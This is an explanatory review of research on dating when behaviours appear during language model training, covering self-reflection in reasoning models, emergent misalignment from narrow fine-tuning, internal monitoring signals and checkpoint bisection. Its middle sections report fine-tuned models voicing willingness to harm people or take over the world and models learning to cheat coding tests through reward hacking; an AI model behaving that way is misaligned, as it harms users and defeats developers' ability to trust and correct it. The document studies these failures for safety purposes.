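These tests show what a model does after someone else has written "Wait,", not how often it would stop to reconsider on its own, and the difference can be large. In *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of its answers to 500 MATH problems. When the researchers gave it the opening of a solution by a model that reflects in nearly every answer, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

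This is weaker evidence of a hidden capability than it may seem. A pre-trained model continues text in the style it is given, so the borrowed opening may have supplied some of the tendency to reflect. The 0.6% figure is more reliable because it came from the model's own answers. The comparison also can't show what reinforcement learning does, because the reflective model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, learned by supervised fine-tuning on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero. Zhu and colleagues say this model was built from Qwen2.5-1.5B, but DeepSeek's supplement lists its base model as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

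The claim that reflection first arose in R1-Zero during reinforcement learning was an ordering error. It happened because a boundary evaluation was missing, and weak elicitation would have made one easy to get wrong. More frequent evaluations during reinforcement learning would not have prevented the error, because even testing at every step would have started too late.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

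Testing one base model can't show when it picked up the habit. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait" in several model families whose developers had published earlier checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they sampled solutions to MATH problems and counted how often the word appeared, in any spelling, per 1,000 tokens. They considered the word absent if the rate was below 0.05.

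The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model has the most complete history, which includes RL-Zero, a version Ai2 trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning.

| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| Mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After reinforcement learning (average of six samplings) | 12.68 | 84.9% |

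The word became common during mid-training, when Ai2 included reasoning traces in the data. Kou and colleagues tested only one checkpoint from this stage, 47,700 steps in, so the word could have become common at any point before then in the stage. But reinforcement learning began later, so the word was certainly common before it started. Anyone who had tested only the finished RL-Zero model could have concluded that reinforcement learning introduced a word that the base model already used about five times per 1,000 tokens.

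It is less certain that the reasoning traces caused the change. Mid-training changed the whole data mixture, and the comparison has no run without the traces. The low rate before mid-training may also partly reflect elicitation. A model that solves 0.1% of the problems probably isn't attempting proper solutions, so it has few chances to reconsider one. Some uses of "wait" also aren't reflective. A panel of annotators read 27 occurrences from each stage and judged 2 from pre-training and 15 from mid-training to be reflective.

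Kou and colleagues made a wider comparison, grouping finished models by training method. Their results support the view that the word usually comes from training data.

| Training route | Models that wrote "wait" afterward | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
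| Further training of a base that already used the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already used the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the top row started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points but almost never introduced the word "wait". One run, Open-Reasoner-Zero, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the MATH problems from 10.8% to 91.4%, but the trained model wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

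The exception is General-Reasoner, which was trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens (about once in 3,400), mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues suggest the word was latent in the base model because Qwen3's pre-training included extra reasoning data.

At such low rates, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning created a behavior or amplified it. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model writes. R1-Zero wrote 512 answers per step, so if they averaged 1,000 tokens, a word that occurs once in 434,190 tokens would appear about once per step. A boundary evaluation of 500 answers with 600 tokens each would miss that word about half the time. An evaluation that finds no "wait" therefore sets an upper limit on the word's rate, but does not show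 that reinforcement learning had no instances of it to reinforce.

The top row also may not apply to a run as long as R1-Zero's. Kou and colleagues' own training runs lasted 400 steps, and all the models had 32 billion parameters or fewer. R1-Zero used "wait" only occasionally until after step 7,000, so someone who stopped that run at step 400 would also have seen almost no uses of it. Steps in different runs aren't equivalent, but a short run can't rule out that self-reflection appears later.

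### What reinforcement learning adds

The evidence still supports the claim that reinforcement learning makes reflection more frequent. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek's counts of "wait" rose, and Liu and colleagues, who challenged the "aha moment", also found more reflection in R1-Zero than in its base model. In OLMo 3's RL-Zero run, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. Longer answers alone can't explain this increase, because the rate is per token. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B also used the word from the start, and its rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

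The size of the increase depends on how researchers sample the answers. At a lower temperature, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of about 12, and 29.1% of its answers reached the length limit. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always increase self-reflection, either. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo 3 base for 400 steps with their own reinforcement learning recipe, which left out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The rate of self-reflection fell to 0.81 times that of the base, whereas in Ai2's run it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step. Since both runs started from the same checkpoint, the training recipe probably explains the difference, though the recipes differed in several ways and each run was done only once.

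A model can say "wait" more often without getting better at spotting mistakes. To test whether OLMo 3 had improved, Kou and colleagues gave its checkpoints partial solutions, either correct or with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo 3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% |
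| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The trained model raised more false alarms than the base model, but its rate of responding to real errors rose much more, so the gap between the two rates widened from 27 to 48 percentage points. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning did more than make the model repeat a word it inherited from the base model. The base model could already distinguish the two cases to some extent, so training improved an existing ability. The result also comes from only one training run and covers only one kind of error.

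Automated judges can get the direction of such changes wrong. In a blind check of 60 sentences from the base model and from late in the RL-Zero run, human annotators estimated that the share of sentences revising an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model used as a judge reported a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it counted revisions in the base model's answers that the annotators didn't. A second judge agreed with the annotators. The human estimates are rough with so few sentences, but a judge that overcounts reflection in base models would make reinforcement learning look less important than it is. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by also requiring key phrases, and Essential AI checked its classifier against human labels.

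A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. But if the base model had a 15.6% chance on every problem, it would solve 93% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but much of the gain could still come from making rare successes reliable. Kou and colleagues cite several papers concluding that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do.

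Liu and colleagues point out that a model can't learn through reinforcement learning from a problem it never solves. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get equal rewards, and each answer's score is zero. However, this limits only what the model can learn from that problem at that moment. Practice on easier problems could help the model solve a harder one, which it could then learn from directly, so the set of problems it can solve might grow in stages over long training.

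The rise in EvoLM's 16-attempt score after reinforcement learning fits this possibility. But a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems. Finding out how many would require giving it many more attempts.

Reflection did become more frequent during reinforcement learning, and neither evaluation spacing nor elicitation weakens that claim. Measuring the size of the increase still requires a boundary evaluation, and nobody has published the rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens for R1-Zero's base model under the conditions DeepSeek used.

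### Whether reflection improves answers

Finding reflection in a base model has almost no bearing on whether reflection is useful, which Liu and colleagues examined separately. They sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

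Reflection could still be useful even if answers that contain it are less accurate than average. A model may reflect mostly when an attempt is going badly, just as people who visit a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't, and reflection could rescue some of those attempts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may also help the model find better methods during training.

Directly changing the amount of reflection avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues found a direction in the models' internal activity associated with reflection, and strengthened or weakened it while the models wrote. Strengthening it raised accuracy on reasoning tests by up to 12%, while weakening it shortened the answers by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. Apparently, reflection can help, but much of it was unnecessary. However, changing the models' internal activity may have affected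 more than reflection.

OLMo 3's solutions to one problem show that a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. The base model wrote it 10 times, including in questions such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final RL-Zero checkpoint wrote it 36 times in a solution only slightly longer, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right.

In another experiment, Kou and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which did not use the word "wait", and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions that included sentences beginning with "Wait". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and it did not use the word once in about three million tokens. Many of the fine-tuned model's answers had reached the length limit, which could have favored shorter answers without the word,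 but the word also disappeared almost completely under a much higher limit.

The model evidently did not need to write "wait" to get better at mathematics, but it may have checked its work in other words or without writing the checks down. No evaluation schedule could settle whether it did, because that would take evidence of how reflection affects answers, rather than when it first appeared.

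## Does emergent misalignment follow the learning of the fine-tuning task?

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that a language model develops after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a willingness to hurt people or a wish to take over the world. Matched models fine-tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

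Emergent misalignment is a behavior rather than a skill, but researchers date it the same way, by testing a series of checkpoints. The comparison with secure-code models makes it unlikely that the misalignment was there before fine-tuning. It is less clear whether it appears only after the model has learned the fine-tuning task or while the model is still learning it. If it appears only afterward, a developer can stop training before then and keep the skill without the misalignment, but if the two grow together, stopping early means giving up part of the skill.

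### Evidence that the task comes first

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) argues that misalignment emerges after the model learns the fine-tuning task. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code, and trained a secure-code control for each. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each run went through 5,400 examples once, in 43 steps, and they ran nearly all the models twice with different random seeds.

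In the misalignment test, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. A run counted as emergently misaligned if the insecure-code model scored significantly lower than its secure-code control.

Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both runs, and three others met it in one. For each of these seven runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found the last "safe" checkpoint, where the two versions did not differ significantly. They then calculated how much of the task the model had learned by then, as a share of the total change in its code-security score.

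| Model and run | Final gap in alignment score | Last safe step | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second run | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second run | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
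| Llama-3.1-70B, second run | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long, and that stopping early usually prevents it.

The spacing of the checkpoints can't have reversed this order, because the researchers measured task learning and misalignment at the same checkpoints. If learning 90% of the task counts as having learned it, the model learned the task before becoming misaligned in five of the seven runs. In the other two, it was below 90% at the last safe checkpoint and misaligned by the next one, so the order is undetermined.

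However, the gap between the two events may be very short. Schreiber and Goldstein say that they saved a checkpoint every five steps, but the last safe steps in the table are all multiples of four, and none is a multiple of five. Their other results include last safe steps of 1, 2, 3 and 31. They probably tested every four steps, with a few extra checkpoints. On that schedule, the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run passed 90% of the task by step 8 and became detectably misaligned between steps 8 and 12, so the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 12 steps.

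### Dating onset by statistical significance

A significance test with few or noisy scores detects misalignment late, just as an evaluation with too few questions detects a capability late. This biases the results toward the conclusion that the model learns the fine-tuning task before it becomes misaligned.

The test was much more sensitive for some models than for others. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run, a final gap of 1.34 points was not significant (p = .205), while a gap of 1.00 points in Qwen3-30B-Base was significant (p < .001). The second DeepSeek-V3.1-Base run had a gap of 2.29 points (p = .010), which implies a standard error of about 0.89, so a gap in that run had to reach about 1.7 points to be significant. Both Qwen3-235B runs ended with smaller gaps than that, so the checkpoint at step 36 could have been more misaligned than a fully trained Qwen3-235B and still have counted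 as safe.

A standard error of 0.89 is also surprisingly large. Scores from 0 to 10 can't have a standard deviation much above 5, so with 720 scores per model the standard error of the difference could be at most about 0.26. For it to reach 0.89, at least one of the two models must have had no more than about 70 usable scores. Schreiber and Goldstein left out completions that the judge had classed as code, and a base model fine-tuned on code may often write code. The late date for this run is therefore weak evidence that misalignment began late.

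The rule for choosing the last safe checkpoint adds to the delay. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backward from the end of training and stopped at the first checkpoint without a significant difference, so a single missed detection can make misalignment seem to start many steps late. Suppose a model is fully misaligned from step 12, and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that all seven tests from step 12 to step 36 detect it is 0.8^7, or 21%. In the other 79% of cases, the rule dates misalignment too late.

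The two runs with the largest final gaps also have the earliest dates. This could be because a faster-growing gap becomes large enough to detect sooner, or because misalignment that starts earlier has longer to grow. The pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Comparing a percentage with a yes/no result

Schreiber and Goldstein measured task learning as a percentage but misalignment as a yes/no result. Even if the two grew in exact proportion, the model would have learned a good part of the task before the misalignment became significant.

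A final gap with p = .001 is 3.29 standard errors wide, and a gap becomes significant at 1.96. If the standard error stays the same throughout the run, the gap becomes significant at 60% of its final size. If the gap also grows in proportion to task learning, the model would have learned 60% of the task by then. Six of the seven runs had p-values below .001, so their figures would be below 60%. The figure for the seventh, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, would be 76%.

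The actual figures, from 75% to 100%, are all above 60%, so the choice of scale explains part of the apparent lag but probably not all of it. The second Qwen3-235B run, at 75%, is close enough to 60% that one or two missed detections could explain the difference.

DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the best evidence that the lag is real. In its first run, the gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models stayed near zero until step 8, when the model had already learned 93% of the task, and then grew sharply. Low statistical power probably doesn't explain this lag, because it can hide a moderate gap but doesn't usually make the measured gap near zero at successive checkpoints.

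### Other tests of the same models

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested the models on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs. In 11 of them, the models had learned an average of 99% of the task at the last safe checkpoint. In two of these 11 runs, that checkpoint was step 40, so the evidence of a decline probably comes from the finished model alone.

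In the other two runs, truthfulness fell much earlier. In the second run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last safe checkpoint by this measure was step 3, when the model had learned only 5.9% of the task. On the sentence test, which had very few usable scores, the same run stayed "safe" until step 36. So whether this model became misaligned before or after learning the task depends on the test.

Ordinary prompts may also fail to reveal misalignment that is already there. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models from their early-stopping experiment extra instructions that encouraged bad behavior, such as to be evil. They counted completions that scored 3 or lower as misaligned. Under three of these instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained model and 21–27% for the secure-code control. For this model, stopping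 early seems to have hidden the misalignment more than it prevented it.

DeepSeek-V3.1 again fits the original claim better. When told to be evil, the early-stopped model gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the control and 74% for the fully trained model. With 240 completions in each condition, the standard error of a difference is about 4.5 percentage points, so the early-stopped model may not differ much from the control. (Instructions like these partly measure how readily a model plays along, which is not the same as misalignment that appears unprompted.)

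### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

Insecure code has little obvious connection to questions about violence or power. When the fine-tuning data are closer to the behavior being tested, misalignment appears much sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned on the sentence test. In eleven of them, the last safe checkpoint came within the first four steps, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint.

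At those checkpoints, the training loss had completed an average of 38.6% of its total fall. Schreiber and Goldstein compare this with the 93% for code, but that figure comes from code-security scores instead of loss, so the size of the difference means little. The finding that misalignment appeared before most of the fall in loss is more certain, because significance testing tends to date misalignment too late rather than too early. Some of this misalignment may be the task itself, though, because a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will do worse on questions about human safety.

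Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment usually grows as a model learns the fine-tuning task. They compared training loss with alignment scores for several models and narrow datasets, including insecure code and risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment increased logarithmically as the loss fell. In some cases, the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off.

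They also tried several learning-rate schedules on the financial advice, looking for a run with both lower loss and better alignment than another. The largest advantage they found was small, and it shrank as they used more evaluation questions, which suggests it was mostly noise. Comparing alignment with loss instead of training steps largely avoids the spacing problem, because each score is paired with the loss of the same model.

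A logarithmic relationship could also make misalignment look later than it is. Suppose each halving of the loss adds the same amount of misalignment, and the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.1, which is four halvings. When the loss reaches 0.2, it has completed 93% of its fall, but only three-quarters of the misalignment has appeared. Someone watching the loss would think the model had nearly finished learning before the last quarter of the misalignment appeared, even though the two changed together throughout. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress in code security rather than loss, so this doesn't directly explain their result, but "93% learned" may similarly leave out changes that matter for misalignment.

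Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used a fixed threshold instead of a significance test. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tested them every 10 steps for about 120 steps, and labeled a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The advantage of a fixed threshold is that the same amount of misalignment counts as onset in every model, although noise can still shift the measured onset.

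Nghiem and colleagues' main timing results cover 24 runs on harmful financial, medical, legal and security advice. About 9 of every 13 checkpoints in these runs were dangerous, meaning that their misalignment rate was above 6%. If the rate stayed above 6% once it got there, a typical run crossed that threshold between steps 30 and 40, about a third of the way through. This fits the early onset in the medical experiment, but Nghiem and colleagues did not report when the models learned the fine-tuning task, so the results can't show whether misalignment appeared before or after that.

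In one test, a predictor of misalignment based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results, because loss can track misalignment closely within one dataset and still predict it badly on another.

Reinforcement learning can also produce misalignment alongside the behavior it rewards. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks whose tests could be cheated. Misalignment on unrelated evaluations rose as the models learned to cheat. If cheating and misalignment first appear at the same evaluation, either could have come first. Cheating is closer to misalignment than solving the programming problem is, so the result does not show when misalignment would appear relative to learning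 an honest task.

### Looking for the transition inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the onset of misalignment in a model's weights or internal activity. These measurements often require less compute than generating and scoring hundreds of answers, so researchers can take them at more checkpoints. But if researchers measure an internal change more often than the behavior, the internal change can seem to come first when it did not.

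Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained a very small LoRA adapter (the set of added weights) and found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behavior. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction the adapter's weights were moving. Their measure of this turn compares the weights at one step with those five steps earlier and five steps later, so it needs closely spaced checkpoints.

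In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce this result with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, for about 700 steps each. In the first phase they saw a turn near step 200, but it did not match the rise in misalignment. They saw no similar turn in the later phases, although the model became aligned again within five steps of switching to safe advice.

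The mismatch near step 200 is hard to interpret. Rao and colleagues saved the weights every five steps and tested behavior at "every 25th checkpoint", which could mean every 25 steps or every 125. If the tests were 125 steps apart, misalignment could have begun at any point between steps 125 and 250, so we can't tell whether it began before or after the turn. They also seem to compare the turn from a run that used a single small adapter to misalignment scores from a run that used larger adapters throughout the model. If so, the two measurements need not match.

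Rao and colleagues also found that the rapid recovery was mostly an effect of answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again in the third phase. How quickly a model changes can therefore depend on features of the data unrelated to safety, so the timing on one dataset may not generalize to others.

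*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (Fierro and Roger, 2025) compared the weight changes during fine-tuning with a direction associated with misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this comparison can detect emergent misalignment without a behavioral test, though so far only in models with about 7 billion parameters. Detecting misalignment from the weights does not by itself show that the weights changed before the behavior did.

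Nghiem and colleagues tested the order more directly. They measured the model's internal activity along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and used these measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers. They measured internal activity and behavior at the same checkpoints. In the 24 runs on harmful advice, the internal signal crossed the 6% line before the behavior in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4.

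In the 16 tied runs, the signal could have come up to 10 steps early or late. If it always came three steps early and the measurements had no noise, about 70% of runs would tie, close to the 67% observed. But the signal would then never come late, and it came late as often as early. These results therefore provide no evidence of a consistent order. Nghiem and colleagues recommend the signal as a way to screen checkpoints that takes little compute, not as an advance warning.

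Their experiments also show that a schedule suited to one training method may be too sparse for another. With LoRA, the internal changes built up over roughly 60 steps. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the changes had leveled off by step 10, so almost the whole transition fell between the first two checkpoints.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025), alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behavior and got worse last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. This supports the idea that misalignment comes late, but small changes are harder to detect than large ones, so the change in alignment could appear last even if it began at the same time as the others. Schreiber and Goldstein also write that alignment got worse at 97% of training. They may have misread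 the 3% figure, which is a share of the change in behavior, not a point in time.

### The missing checkpoints of GPT-4o

Nobody outside OpenAI can run the same analysis on GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model. Schreiber and Goldstein tried to create their own checkpoints by splitting the data and fine-tuning in stages, for example on 100 examples and then on the next 100. They saw no measurable change with small portions and missed the transition with large ones, and they did not search for a size in between.

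Fine-tuning on small portions might have worked if it had continued, since changes too small to measure can add up. At 100 examples per portion, the full set of 5,400 would take 54 fine-tuning jobs, each followed by an evaluation. The results might still differ from those of the original run, because each job probably starts with a fresh learning-rate schedule.

Schreiber and Goldstein instead fine-tuned GPT-4o once at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the insecure-code task, while the gap in alignment score fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points. GPT-4o can therefore learn most of the task with much less misalignment. But both figures come from finished models, so they don't show whether GPT-4o learns the task before it becomes misaligned during ordinary fine-tuning.

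## How to find an ordering error in an existing record

Other researchers found the ordering error about self-reflection by running a test that DeepSeek had not reported. Some ordering errors take less work to find, and the easiest checks use only the existing results.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 24,000 steps, saves the weights every 250 steps and runs three tests every 2,000 steps. Fine-tuning begins right after step 13,000. The model passes a test if it gets at least half of the answers fully right. According to the developer's record, the model learned to sort lists at step 10,000, convert units at step 14,000 and solve logic puzzles at step 20,000. The model therefore seems to have learned to convert units and solve logic puzzles after fine-tuning began.

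### Replacing dates with intervals

The developer should first look up the last failed test before each of these dates.

| Capability | Last failed test | First passed test | Order relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 8,000 | 10,000 | Before |
| Unit conversion | 12,000 | 14,000 | Undetermined |
| Logic puzzles | 18,000 | 20,000 | After |

This costs nothing, and it shows that only unit conversion needs more work.

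A peak in a score needs a wider interval than an onset. If a score rises and then falls, the true peak could lie anywhere between the tests just before and just after the one with the highest result.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Onda, Bailey and Farrell, 2026) examines when scores peak in models that match images with text. The researchers fine-tuned six models on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using four training methods. At 11 checkpoints per run, they tested how well the model matched images with class names and, separately, with descriptions that left the name out. They then counted how often the description score peaked before, at or after the checkpoint with the best class-name score, which is the one a developer would normally keep. They compared the two peaks only within each run, because checkpoint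 numbers from different schedules don't correspond.

| Images in the description test | Peak before | Peak at | Peak after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| Three variants of ImageNet | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Three sets of birds and butterflies | 65 | 7 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are uninformative, because the best class-name score came at the final checkpoint in all 24 runs. The count of 65 is also weak evidence, because if a score fluctuated with no trend, the highest of 11 results would come before the last one ten times out of eleven, or in about 65 of 72 cases. The size of the declines is better evidence. In 54 of the 65 cases, the score fell by more than 0.5 percentage points between its peak and the final checkpoint, while repeated tests of a single checkpoint differed by about 0.18 points.

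In another experiment, Onda and colleagues fine-tuned a model on photographs of birds. In one run, the description score on unfamiliar birds was highest after 20 passes through the data, and the class-name score was highest after 60. But they tested this run after 12, 20, 60 and 75 passes, with no tests in between. The description score could have peaked anywhere from 12 to 60 passes and the class-name score anywhere from 20 to 75, so we can't tell which peaked first.

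### Thinning the record

The developer can also thin the record, as Adolph and colleagues did with the infant data, to see how much the apparent order depends on particular tests. The table dates each capability by its first detection. For each spacing between tests, it shows how many of the possible starting points make the capability seem to appear after fine-tuning.

| Tests kept | Thinned records | Sorting seems to follow | Unit conversion seems to follow |
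|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every second | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Every third | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Every fourth | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Every sixth | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The model passed the sorting test twice before fine-tuning, at steps 10,000 and 12,000. The order stays right as long as the thinned record includes at least one of these two tests. In general, if the model passed m tests of a capability before the intervention and the developer keeps every kth test, the order reverses in a share 1 − m/k of the thinned records, or in none if k is at most m. If the model passed only one test before the intervention, keeping every second test reverses the order in half of the thinned records. The developer should double-check that one test, since the whole conclusion depends on it.

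Unit conversion keeps its place in the order under thinning, but a test of the saved checkpoints will show that this place is wrong. Deleting tests can only delay a first detection, so a capability that already seems to follow an intervention will seem to follow it in every thinned record, whether or not it really did. Stability under thinning can't show that the original tests were frequent enough, because any test missing from the original record is missing from the thinned records too. For the same reason, thinning can't reveal a capability that appeared and disappeared between two tests.

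Instability is more informative than stability, because if removing every second test changes many of the orders, the original schedule probably missed some too. In the infant motor study, sensitivity fell sharply as soon as the researchers dropped every second day's data, so even the daily records probably missed some changes.

Thinning is less misleading when orders are based on intervals. It can leave such an order undetermined, but it can't reverse it as long as the tests are accurate and the model keeps what it learns. For example, if the developer keeps only the tests at steps 4,000, 12,000 and 20,000, the order of logic puzzles and fine-tuning becomes undetermined.

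### Testing saved checkpoints by bisection

Seven saved checkpoints lie between steps 12,000 and 14,000, and the developer has tested none of them. If only the order matters, the developer can test just the checkpoint at step 13,000, the last one before fine-tuning. The model passes, so it could convert units before fine-tuning began, and the developer corrects the record.

To date the onset more precisely, the developer can keep testing the checkpoint in the middle of the remaining interval, a method known as bisection. The model passes at step 12,500 and fails at step 12,250, so the onset lies between them. This takes three tests instead of seven, and the difference grows with the number of checkpoints.

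Baherwani and colleagues used this method to find when Pythia models gained capabilities. They assumed that a model never loses a capability, so a run that lacked one at the final checkpoint had never gained it. They therefore tested the final checkpoint first. Each run needed at most eight more tests, so their 50 runs needed no more than 450 tests per task, compared with 7,700 for testing every checkpoint.

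The models were given one prompt per task, with tasks such as copying a string, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The onset varied between prompts for the same task as well as between runs, so a date from one prompt may not hold for the whole task. A developer who uses bisection should repeat the search with several prompts and report the range.

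Baherwani and colleagues also restored most of a capability by inserting attention patterns from one checkpoint into the checkpoint before it, which gives another way to check such a date. They chose which 16 heads to change by replacing one head's pattern at a time and ranking the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the right answer. On the copying task, two of these heads spread their attention almost evenly at the earlier checkpoint. At the later checkpoint, one attended mainly to the previous token and the other to the token to copy.

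The earlier model's recovery makes it unlikely that the later model passed by luck, but it doesn't narrow down when the capability appeared. The recovery may also be larger than it would be on a new prompt, because the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the recovery. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top heads for two different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so the models reused some heads across prompts, but far from all.

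### Reversals and unreliable tests

Bisection can give the wrong date if the model gains a capability, loses it and regains it. The search always ends with a failed test followed by a passed one, but there may be an earlier such pair. Suppose the model could convert units at steps 12,250 and 12,500, failed from 12,750 to 13,250, and passed again from 13,500. Bisection would find a failure at 13,000, a pass at 13,500 and a failure at 13,250. It would date the onset to between 13,250 and 13,500, after fine-tuning, and miss the earlier appearance.

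Starting from the final checkpoint adds another risk. Billa tested the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on puzzles about putting things in order. The model got 28% right at step 100,000 but later fell to 4%. With a pass mark of 20%, a search that began at the end of training would conclude that the model never learned the task. (These puzzles are multiple-choice in their original form, so a score near zero may also mean that the model failed to give a valid answer.)

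Checking for such losses, as Baherwani and colleagues did, requires testing some of the checkpoints that bisection skipped. The interval in the invented record has only four untested checkpoints left, so the developer might as well test them all.

Unreliable tests are a more common problem. If each test gives the right result 90% of the time, the chance that all eight are right is 0.9^8, or 43%. One early mistake sends the search into the wrong half, and ordinary bisection never goes back to check the other half. The developer can run each test with three fresh sets of questions and use the majority result. This makes each result right 97.2% of the time and the whole search right 80% of the time. With five sets, the search is right 93% of the time and takes 40 tests, still far fewer than 154.

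Probabilistic bisection uses the tests more efficiently by never ruling out an interval completely. The developer first gives the eight intervals between steps 12,000 and 14,000 equal probabilities of containing the onset. After each test, the developer multiplies the probabilities of the intervals that agree with the result by 0.9 and the others by 0.1, then rescales them all to add up to 100%. The developer then tests the checkpoint that divides the probability most evenly.

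| Result | Onset between 12,250 and 12,500 | Onset before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before any new test | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Pass at 13,000 | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Pass at 12,500 | 44.0% | 97.8% |
| Fail at 12,250 | 72.3% | 96.4% |

After the same three tests, the order is clear, but the exact date is still fairly uncertain. A developer who wants a firmer date can next retest the checkpoint at 12,500 with new questions, which could correct an earlier mistake in the search.

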